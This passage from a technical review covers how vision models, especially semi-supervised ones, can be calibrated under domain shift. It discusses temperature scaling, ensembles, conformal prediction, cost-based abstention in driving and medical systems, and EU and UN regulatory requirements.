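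**Training losses.** After post-hoc calibration, no loss consistently beat ordinary cross-entropy. Without post-hoc calibration, networks trained from scratch with both label smoothing and entropy regularisation had the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks. On Living17 and Entity30, their ECE was half that of cross-entropy. Neither technique alone was as reliable.

Fine-tuned foundation models were better calibrated than networks trained from scratch, both on source images and under shift, whichever correction they received. Size doesn't explain the advantage, because calibration tended to get worse as networks trained from scratch grew larger. The textures also improved the foundation models' calibration under shift.

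Roschewitz and colleagues built ensembles that each averaged the predictions of three networks. The ensembles were better calibrated than their members under every strategy. Fitting a temperature to each member before averaging gave better calibration under shift, while fitting one to the averaged prediction often gave better calibration on source images. A likely reason is that averaging calibrated members makes the ensemble slightly underconfident on source images, so accuracy can fall somewhat before the ensemble becomes overconfident. Fitting a temperature after averaging removes this underconfidence.

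Adding textures often worsened the calibration of ensembles, both on source images and under shift. Fine-tuning foundation models, correcting each with ordinary temperature scaling, and then averaging them gave the best results overall.

### What carries over to semi-supervised networks

None of these 420 networks trained on pseudo-labels, and the smallest labelled calibration set held 6,630 images. Temperature scaling uses the same calculation for any network, so a semi-supervised one should face the same trade-off between source and target. The size of the benefit is much less certain. With 20 calibration labels, 10% would be two textures, and noise in the estimated temperature could easily outweigh their effect.

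The advantage of foundation models may shrink after semi-supervised training. Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained vision transformer with FixMatch, and it was still badly overconfident. Ensembling looks more promising because FixMatch's results vary a lot between training runs, but averaging the runs' predictions can't reveal a mistake that every run learned from the same few labels.

### Using the target's average confidence

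A team with unlabelled target images can try to choose a temperature for them. *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift* (Salvador, Voleti and colleagues, 2021) does this with artificially corrupted source images, whose labels are known.

1. The program makes five copies of the labelled calibration set, each more heavily pixelated than the last, and keeps the original as a sixth set.
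2. It fits a temperature to each of the six sets.
3. It computes the network's average confidence on the unlabelled target images. A random sample of 100 worked about as well as the full set.
4. It uses the temperature from the set with the closest average confidence.

A simpler version fits one temperature to all six sets pooled together and uses no target images. The matched version assumes that if the network is equally confident on two sets of images, it needs the same correction on both, even if one set is pixelated and the other shows sketches.

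The adaptive calibrator ensemble of Zou and colleagues makes a similar assumption. It fits one temperature, $T_{\text{easy}}$, on ordinary source images, and another, $T_{\text{hard}}$, on a selection of them with ten wrong predictions for every right one. It then combines them as

$$\frac1T=\frac{\alpha}{T_{\text{easy}}}+\frac{1-\alpha}{T_{\text{hard}}},\qquad \alpha=\frac{\text{average confidence on the target}}{\text{average confidence on the source}}$$

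This lowered the ResNet-152's ECE on sketches to 10.4%, compared with 15.8% using an ordinary source temperature, without harming calibration on source images. ECE was still 38.1% on the photographs chosen to fool a network. The method assumes that the target images are harder than the source images but easier than the hard set, and that average confidence shows where they lie between the two.

Both methods get a poor signal from overconfident networks. In the fog example, average confidence falls only from 0.98 to 0.95, so $\alpha$ is 0.97. Even with an infinite temperature for the hard set, the corrected confidence in fog is 0.83. The source temperature alone gives 0.84, and accuracy is 0.70. Semi-supervised networks often stay near full confidence on difficult images, so these corrections may adjust confidence least on the images that need it most.

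### Calibrating networks that have adapted to the target

Average confidence can be an even worse signal if the network has already trained on unlabelled target images. Wang and colleagues proposed TransCal for this case in 2020. Instead of relying on average confidence, it estimates the target's ECE by importance weighting and chooses the temperature that minimises this estimate, with further terms to reduce the estimate's bias and variance. TransCal assumes covariate shift and needs source images that resemble the target ones.

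Salvador and colleagues compared these methods on target images the networks had not seen. The table gives ECE in percent. The network for ImageNet sketches trained only on source images, while the others also trained on unlabelled target images. The Office-Home figures are averages over 12 pairs of image styles. In VisDA, the source images are computer-generated objects and the target images are real photographs. DAN and MCC are adaptation methods.

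| Correction | ImageNet sketches | Office-Home | VisDA, DAN | VisDA, MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.3 | 14.0 | 21.1 | 23.6 |
| Source temperature | 16.1 | 13.9 | 19.2 | 24.0 |
| TransCal | 52.2 | 11.3 | 25.6 | 24.8 |
| Corrupted set with matching confidence | 10.7 | 14.3 | 7.8 | 23.3 |
| All corrupted sets pooled | 15.9 | 12.5 | 5.3 | 22.4 |

TransCal had the lowest average ECE on Office-Home, but it more than doubled ECE on the sketches and raised it for all six adaptation methods tested on VisDA. Salvador and colleagues blame poor importance weights for its failures on networks trained only on source images, whose features differ greatly between the two domains. That doesn't explain the VisDA results, where the networks had been adapted to the target domain. They were also testing a rival to their own method, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

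Matching by confidence worked best on the sketches but slightly raised average ECE on Office-Home. For four of the 12 pairs, it gave exactly the same ECE as the source temperature. It had probably chosen the uncorrupted set, because the adapted network was about as confident on target images as on clean source ones. For the shift from artistic images to clip art, ECE was 28%.

*PseudoCal* (2023) uses no source data. It blends pairs of target images, as in mixup, and uses the network's predictions for the originals to label the blends. It then fits a temperature on these labelled blends. The method assumes that confidence and accuracy are related in the same way on the blends as on the real target images. This is plausible for low-confidence predictions, since blending in another image easily changes them, but a confident mistake is more likely to remain after blending. If the network labels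 a cyclist "pedestrian" both before and after blending, its prediction for the blend counts as correct.

### When the pseudo-labels supply the answers

Blending is necessary because a network's own pseudo-labels are useless for fitting a temperature. With those labels, the loss is the same min-entropy that FixMatch reduces in training, and lowering the temperature always lowers it. In the fog example, the loss is 0.049 at a temperature of 1 and 0.002 at 0.5, and it keeps falling as the temperature approaches zero, where the network would be certain of every answer, including the 30% it gets wrong.

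A confidence mask doesn't help, because the pseudo-labels that pass it still match the network's predictions. Labels from a second network help only to the extent that it makes different mistakes. Suppose two networks are each right on 70% of target images and agree on 90%, because they learned many of the same errors. A temperature fitted to the second network's labels would give the first an average confidence of about 0.90, 20 points too high. An averaged teacher is a poor choice of second network because it is made from the student's own past weights and so tends to share its mistakes.

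*PseudoCal* reports that calibrating a model on its raw predictions and pseudo-labels is unreliable under domain shift. Using a small random sample of target images with true labels avoids checking the model against its own predictions, although a sample of 20 images would leave the same noise as before.

### Segmentation calibrators on corrupted street scenes

A few segmentation images provide millions of labelled pixels for calibration, so researchers can fit much more flexible corrections. In July 2026, Kirscher and colleagues tested whether such corrections still work under a shift. They trained ensembles of five supervised networks on Cityscapes, fitted the corrections on 50 clean images and used another 50 to choose settings. They then applied the corrections unchanged to images with added noise, blur, brightness, compression or fog.

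The table gives results, in percent, for ensembles that average their members' probabilities. Boundary ECE is the boundary-aware measure described earlier, and the Dice score measures the overlap between predicted and true regions.

| Correction | ECE, clean | ECE, mild | ECE, strong | Boundary ECE, strong | Dice, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4 | 4.6 | 8.7 | 19.0 | 68.2 |
| Temperature scaling | 1.1 | 3.9 | 6.2 | 10.9 | 68.2 |
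| Separate matrix for each predicted class | 3.2 | 3.5 | 7.6 | 15.6 | 57.7 |
| The same, keeping the order of classes | 3.5 | 4.0 | 6.5 | 11.3 | 68.2 |

Temperature scaling reduced ECE by three quarters on clean images but by less than a third under strong corruption. The corrected ECE rose from 1.1% on clean images to 3.9% under mild corruption, which is odd because the uncorrected ECE hardly changed.

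The flexible correction in the third row multiplies the logits by a different matrix for each predicted class, so it has to fit 8,400 numbers instead of one. It can change the predicted classes, and under strong corruption it relabelled 11% of pixels and cut the Dice score by more than 10 points. The version in the last row can't reorder the classes, so it doesn't change the segmentation, but it was no better than temperature scaling on these measures.

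Kirscher and colleagues also identify a flaw in some flexible corrections. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the original softmax probabilities, but it can change the probabilities after correction. Suppose a correction doubles the logit for "pedestrian" and leaves "cyclist" alone. The logits (1, 0) and (11, 10) both give pedestrian a probability of 0.73. The correction changes them to (2, 0) and (22, 10), which give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.99999.

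Using log probabilities as inputs instead of raw logits removes this dependence. The change lowered ECE under strong corruption from 11.0% to 8.2% for a single-matrix correction applied to ensembles that average logits.

The ensembles themselves improved calibration, more so when they averaged probabilities rather than logits. Under strong corruption, a single network had an ECE of 15.3%, which fell to 12.4% with averaged logits and 8.7% with averaged probabilities. But averaging logits gave the better Dice score, 70.2% versus 68.2%. All these networks learned from 2,975 fully labelled images, so the results don't show how the corrections would work after self-training.

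### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction instead returns a set of classes, such as {pedestrian, cyclist}, and guarantees how often the set contains the true class. The following steps give 90% coverage using a trained classifier and $n$ held-out labelled images.

1. It gives each held-out image the score $1-p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network assigns to the true class.
2. It sorts the scores and takes the one at position $0.9(n+1)$, rounded up, as the cut-off $q$.
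3. For a new image, it returns every class whose probability is at least $1-q$.

With 19 held-out images, the cut-off is the 18th smallest score. If that is 0.60, a new image with probabilities of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05 gets a set of two classes. In general, for a permitted error rate $\alpha$,

$$P(\text{true class in the set})\ge 1-\alpha$$

The guarantee requires the held-out and new images to be exchangeable, meaning that any ordering of them is equally likely. The new image's score is then equally likely to take any position among the 20 scores, so it falls within the first 18 at least 90% of the time. The network doesn't have to be calibrated. If it is badly overconfident, it gives the true class a tiny probability when it is wrong, which raises the cut-off and produces larger sets.

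The guarantee is an average over possible held-out sets, so a team with few labels can get coverage well below 90%. With 19 images, the coverage of a single cut-off has a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points around 90%, compared with about 1 point for 1,000 images. With fewer than nine images, the method has to return every class to guarantee 90%. The guarantee is also an average over images, so coverage can be 95% by day and 70% at night.

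Domain shift breaks the exchangeability that conformal prediction needs for its coverage guarantee. Suppose each prediction set contains every class with a probability of at least 0.40, and the true class meets that cut-off on 90% of source images but only 70% of foggy ones. Coverage then drops from 90% to 70%. The sets may not grow to reflect this, since an overconfident network can still give one class nearly all the probability. Importance weights can restore the guarantee under covariate shift, but only if they are accurate and the two domains overlap.

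In semi-supervised training, held-out images are not exchangeable with future images if only the held-out images were in the unlabelled training set. The network may be more confident on images it has trained on, even without their labels. A team should therefore keep its calibration images out of both the labelled and unlabelled training sets.

Pseudo-labelled calibration images change what the guarantee covers. If the program calibrates on the network's own predictions for target images, the sets contain the predicted class at least 90% of the time. When 30% of those predictions are wrong, the guarantee for the true class falls to

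$$P(\text{true class in the set})\ge 0.90-0.30=0.60$$

If the cut-off admits only classes with a probability of at least 0.80, no set can hold more than one class, and the set for any wrongly predicted image leaves out the correct class. Coverage is then at most 70%, although the target was 90% and every set looks precise.

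## Uncertainty estimates in driving and medical systems

A self-driving car or a diagnosis program has to use its confidence in a prediction to decide whether to act on it, abstain, take a cautious step such as slowing down, or call in a person. The best choice depends on how likely a mistake is and how serious it would be.

### When to act and when to abstain

Suppose a correct prediction costs nothing, a wrong one costs $c_{\text{error}}$ and abstaining costs $c_{\text{abstain}}$. If a prediction has probability $p$ of being right, acting on it has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,c_{\text{error}}$. Acting is therefore cheaper than abstaining when

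$$(1-p)\,c_{\text{error}}<c_{\text{abstain}},\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>1-\frac{c_{\text{abstain}}}{c_{\text{error}}}$$

If abstaining has a loss of 5 and an error has a loss of 100, the confidence threshold is 0.95. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two losses, so both could be measured in money or in minutes of a doctor's time.

The rule requires the true probability, but the system has only its confidence. In the earlier fog example, the model had a confidence of 0.95 on 70 shifted images. If that confidence were accurate, the model would make 3.5 errors on average, at a cost of 350, the same as abstaining on all 70. But 21 of the predictions were wrong, so acting on all 70 costs 2,100, six times as much. With an accurate confidence of 0.70, the system would have abstained.

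The expected loss from abstaining includes the mistakes of whoever takes over. If a review has a loss of 3, a misread scan has a loss of 100, and the doctor misreads 2% of scans, the expected loss from abstaining is 3 + 0.02 × 100, or 5, and the confidence threshold for acting without review is 0.95. If the new scanner's images are also harder for the doctor, who misreads 10% of them, the expected loss rises to 13 and the threshold drops to 0.87. For a car, on the same scale, stopping might have an expected loss of 5 in a car park and 40 in a motorway lane, which would put the thresholds at 0.95 and 0.60.

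A car can also slow down, which is less disruptive than stopping and makes a mistake less serious. The table gives invented penalties for a car whose network estimates the probability that a pedestrian is in its path.

| Action | Cost if a pedestrian is there | Cost if the road is clear |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 1,000 | 0 |
| Slow down | 100 | 2 |
| Stop | 20 | 20 |

Continuing has the lowest expected cost if the probability of a pedestrian is below about 0.2%, and stopping has the lowest above about 18%. In between, the car should slow down. Suppose the true probability is 1%, but the network estimates 0.1%. The car continues, at an expected cost of 10, when slowing down would have had an expected cost of 3. The network's confidence that the road is clear is only 0.9 percentage points too high, which would barely affect its ECE.

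The harm an error does also depends on which wrong class the network chooses. Williams and colleagues point out that a robot may drive forward if it mistakes a horse for a static object. If it mistakes the horse for another moving object, it may predict the horse's movements badly. Confident errors matter less when later steps can filter them out, for example when a mapping program combines several views of a place by majority vote. Williams and colleagues consider confident errors more hazardous than excessive caution when perception leads directly to action.

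### The cost of too much caution

Too much caution can still make a system useless. For each method, Williams and colleagues looked for the threshold that maximized the share of pixels that were either correct and certain or wrong and uncertain. On the Scottish images, this share was 65% for one method that measures distance from the training data and 63% for an ensemble of five networks. But the distance-based method reached 65% by rejecting nearly everything, and almost none of its pixels were correct and certain. The London-first version of γ-SSL reached 78%, with 43% of pixels correct and certain.

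Abstention can also produce more cases than people can review. Suppose a hospital takes 400 scans a day and its doctors can review 100 of the cases on which the program abstains. With the old scanner, the program abstains on 20% of scans, or 80 a day. With a new scanner, it abstains on half, or 200 a day, so the queue grows by 100 patients a day. The harm from abstaining then rises with every extra case, although the rule above treats it as fixed. Raising the threshold to make up for overconfidence could therefore make some diagnoses late instead of wrong.

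### Good averages and dangerous groups

Suppose a program assigns a confidence of 0.95 to each of 10,000 scans from a hospital that has just added a second scanner. The table uses the same costs of 5 and 100.

| | Old scanner | New scanner | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Correct predictions | 9,100 | 400 | 9,500 |
| Accuracy | 95.8% | 80% | 95% |
| Cost of acting | 40,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
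| Cost of abstaining | 47,500 | 2,500 | 50,000 |

The program's overall ECE is zero, yet its confidence is 15 points too high on the new scanner. Acting and abstaining look equally good in the combined figures, but acting on the old scanner's images and abstaining on the new one's would lower the total cost to 42,500. Combined figures for a large hospital network can likewise hide miscalibration at one hospital.

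Rare classes need a different check because overall calibration can hide failures on them. If 50 of 10,000 people have a disease, a program that answers "healthy" for everyone with confidence 0.995 is perfectly calibrated and misses every case. Measuring calibration separately for the 50 ill people would expose the problem, but even a well-calibrated program tends to look overconfident on images whose true class is rare, because grouping them this way selects many of its mistakes.

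A team should measure calibration in groups that the system can identify before it answers, such as scanner, hospital, age or predicted class. For rare classes, the team should also report the share of true cases that the system misses.

Small objects can have little weight in an average over pixels. A pedestrian 80 metres away covers about 1/64 as many pixels as one 10 metres away, so errors on the distant pedestrian hardly affect the ECE, even though a car at motorway speed needs to detect that person. Counting objects by distance, rather than counting pixels, gives the distant ones their proper weight.

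All these checks use up labels. As calculated earlier, estimating an accuracy of 90% to within 5 points takes about 140 labelled images. Five hospitals, three types of scanner and four age groups make 60 groups of images, which would need 8,400 labels. At a 5% false-alarm rate for each group, about three would also look miscalibrated by chance. It therefore makes sense to choose the most important groups before seeing the results.

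### Error detection on a moving vehicle

Williams and colleagues tested a semi-supervised model under domain shift on driving images, though they measured how well uncertainty separates correct from incorrect pixel predictions, not ECE. The table compares methods by how many times they run a network on each image. KITTI is another street-image dataset. Dropout and the ensemble are scored here by the entropy of their averaged predictions, so the dropout figures differ from those given earlier.

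| Method | Passes per image | AUROC, London | AUROC, Scotland | AUROC, KITTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from training data | One | 0.483 | 0.510 | 0.501 |
| Softmax confidence | One | 0.723 | 0.674 | 0.785 |
| Distilled dropout | One | 0.697 | 0.676 | 0.855 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Several | 0.727 | 0.735 | 0.864 |
| Ensemble of ten | Ten | 0.603 | 0.608 | 0.828 |
| γ-SSL | One | 0.895 | 0.776 | 0.888 |

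More passes don't guarantee better error detection. The ensemble of ten was worse than softmax confidence in London and Scotland, and slightly worse than an ensemble of five. Distilled dropout trains a single network to reproduce the uncertainty that dropout gets from several passes. It almost matched dropout on KITTI but scored 0.06 lower in Scotland, perhaps because learning to copy uncertainty on familiar images doesn't prepare a network for unfamiliar ones.

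γ-SSL's advantage was small on KITTI, where supervised ensembles already labelled about 80% of pixels correctly. Its AUPR there was 0.951, slightly below the five-network ensemble's 0.956. The extra training on target images was most useful where ordinary networks struggled.

Passes also take time. At the 20 images a second reported earlier, dropout would update the uncertainty estimate for each of a car's six cameras every 0.3 seconds. At 110 km/h the car would travel about 9 metres between updates, compared with 1 metre for γ-SSL. A manufacturer could run the passes in parallel, but that takes more hardware, and an ensemble has to keep every network in memory.

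An uncertainty estimate can be fast without being reliable enough to act on. At its best threshold on the London data, γ-SSL had 62.5% of pixels correct and certain and 20.5% wrong and uncertain. It labelled about 70% of all pixels correctly, so roughly 9% were wrong and certain. This means about 13% of the pixels it marked as certain were wrong. If each of these certain pixels were a separate decision, with a penalty of 5 for abstaining and 100 for acting on a wrong label, the average penalty would be 13 for acting and 5 for abstaining.

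A vehicle can combine several frames before it acts, but errors across those frames are rarely independent. If a network were wrong in 5% of frames and its errors were independent, it would be wrong in all of three frames about once in 8,000 times. But a cyclist with an unusual load may differ just as much from the training data in every frame, and the chance of three errors could then be close to 5%.

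### Calibration on medical scans

The best-documented case in medical imaging uses supervised models. Roschewitz and colleagues studied four tasks, including one that sorts mammograms into four breast density classes. The mammogram task gives the clearest evidence about a new scanner because only the scanner changes, while in the chest X-ray task the patients and prevalence change too.

Roschewitz and colleagues fixed the strength of label smoothing and entropy regularisation in advance for all tasks, using calibration on unshifted images. A hospital would face the same restriction, because it can't tune a program on labelled images from a scanner it hasn't bought yet. The researchers also kept the version of each network with the best balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy over the classes. This avoids selecting a network just because it does well on the common classes, but the ordinary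 ECE still gives most weight to those classes.

Research has found that better calibration under shift often comes with worse calibration on familiar images. This matters for a hospital that adds a new scanner but keeps its old one, because using one correction for both may make the program underconfident on images from the old scanner. If each image file records the scanner model, the hospital could fit a separate temperature for each scanner, provided it had enough labeled images from both.

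There is less evidence on semi-supervised models. Li and colleagues found that self-training had mixed effects on calibration in electron microscope images, but their test involved segmenting tissue rather than diagnosing patients. The TCSeg study of heart and pancreas scans didn't measure calibration. A hospital that wanted to use such a model would have to measure its calibration locally.

### Operating limits and monitoring

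A vehicle's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it is designed to operate safely. It might include dry urban roads by day and exclude snow. Williams and colleagues note that weather, light and the objects on the road can change during a journey. They also note that a robot's ability to check whether it is still within its domain is critical in standards for autonomous vehicles.

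A map and a rain sensor can check some of these limits, but they can't detect every domain shift. A street on a dry day may meet every written condition and still contain vehicles unlike any in the training images. Similarly, a hospital program may be approved for chest X-rays of adults, but a software update to the scanner can make new X-rays differ from the training images. Both systems therefore also need to monitor their own outputs.

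A change in the share of images on which a system abstains can be a useful warning. In the fog example, the share with confidence below 0.95 rose from 20% to 30%. If the true share were still 20%, a sample of 1,000 independent images would usually give a figure between about 17.5% and 22.5%, so the rise would stand out without labels. Average confidence fell only from 0.89 to 0.86.

Such an alarm shows that the images or the classes have changed, but it doesn't measure how many predictions are wrong. It can also fail to go off when a semi-supervised network is confidently wrong about the new images, because the network may abstain no more often than before.

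Detecting those errors requires labels for cases the program handled in practice. Doctors' final diagnoses can supply some, but they may be available mainly for the scans that the program referred to them. If the program wrongly predicts with high confidence that a patient is healthy, nobody may look at the scan again and notice the error. A hospital should therefore also have doctors review a random sample of the confident predictions. It should count errors in this sample separately, because mixing in the referred cases would overstate the error rate.

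### What the law requires

*Article 15* of the EU's AI Act requires AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout their life. Providers must declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, and systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example through backup or fail-safe plans. The article doesn't mention calibration or uncertainty, so a provider could declare a system's accuracy without its expected calibration error (ECE).

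Article 15 requires developers of systems that keep learning after sale to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs. A semi-supervised model that kept training on its own pseudo-labels for a hospital's scans would create such a feedback loop. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in the article's robustness provisions.

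These duties were to apply from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to different dates for different systems.

| System | Date or route |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, for example in biometrics, employment or education | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in medical devices and in vitro diagnostics | 2 August 2028 |
| Safety components in cars | No direct date, through vehicle approval rules |

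Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the August 2028 date covers AI in products listed in Section A of the Act's first annex. Medical devices are in that section. The Commission may still limit some of the duties that apply to them, including those in Article 15, where medical device law already gives equal or better protection. It must specify these cases by 2 August 2027.

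Article 15 doesn't apply directly to vehicles because they are in Section B. Instead, an amendment reproduced by ai-act-law.eu requires the Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it adopts detailed rules for approving automated vehicles. The Omnibus also lets member states allow road tests that check such products against those requirements.

The United Nations adopted more specific rules for vehicles on 24 June 2026, in a regulation and a matching technical standard for automated driving. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) describes the main duties. A system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver within its operational design domain and must fall back safely when necessary. Manufacturers must report collisions, operation outside the domain and other critical events, and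 submit safety data every year.

The regulation binds the countries that adopt it under a 1958 agreement, and Sandhu and colleagues expect the EU to add it to its approval rules. The technical standard covers countries such as the United States, China and Canada, which must each decide whether to make it law.

The UN rules set no fixed performance figures, and so no maximum ECE. They are also based on the assumption that a car's software won't learn on the road in ways that change how it drives. This excludes test-time adaptation such as TENT in the vehicle, although a manufacturer could retrain a network elsewhere, test it and send it to cars as an update.

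Related voluntary standards include ISO 21448 on the safety of a vehicle's intended functions, ISO/PAS 8800 on AI in road vehicles, and UL 4600 on the evaluation of autonomous products.

### Evidence for a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. The UN draft regulation on automated driving systems required safety cases to include claims, arguments and supporting evidence (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*). Test environments, including virtual ones, must also meet strict credibility criteria (UN News, 2026). For uncertainty, the central claim would be that the system's confidence is accurate enough for each decision that depends on it.

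For a semi-supervised model, the evidence should begin with a record of where, when and with which cameras or scanners people collected the unlabelled images, and how they chose them. Footage saved only when a driver intervened, for example, would overrepresent difficult scenes. The record should also include how many pseudo-labels of each class passed the confidence mask, and how many of those were wrong in a labelled random sample. Without this record, nobody can tell which mistakes the network may have reinforced.

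Providers of high-risk systems also have a legal reason to keep such records. Article 10 of the AI Act sets quality criteria for training, validation and testing data, and its opening paragraph does not exempt unlabelled images.

Test images, like calibration images, must stay out of the unlabelled training set. Frames from the same drive look alike, and so do scans of the same patient. A team should therefore assign whole drives and whole patients to either training or testing before training on unlabelled images begins.

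Semi-supervised learning reduces the number of labels needed for training, but not for testing. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of confident predictions are wrong, a team needs 59 labelled test images with no errors, or 93 with one error. To show that the error rate is below 0.1%, it needs about 3,000 with no errors. Each important group needs its own test images in these numbers, and the images must be independent, so 3,000 frames from one drive wouldn't be enough.

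The safety case also needs evidence about abstention. For a car, this includes how long a fallback manoeuvre takes and how early the uncertainty signal arrives. For a hospital, it includes how many referred cases the doctors can handle and how accurately they judge them.

Any update to the network can invalidate its calibration, even if it improves accuracy. The two-class network from the temperature scaling example has a logit difference of 4, an accuracy of 90% and a temperature of 1.82. Its corrected confidence of 0.90 is below the threshold of 0.95, so the system abstains, with a loss of 5 per image. If another round of self-training raises accuracy to 92% and the logit difference to 6, the old temperature gives a confidence of 0.96, and the system acts on every image, with an expected loss of 8 per image. A new temperature of 2.46 would lower confidence to 0.92, and the system would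 abstain again.

A team should therefore refit the temperature and repeat the group tests on held-out labelled images after each update. In the EU, an update may also end a system's exemption from the new duties for high-risk systems. The Omnibus lets providers keep selling a type of high-risk system that was on the market before those duties apply, as long as its design doesn't change significantly, but its explanation doesn't specify whether retraining on new unlabelled images counts as a significant change.
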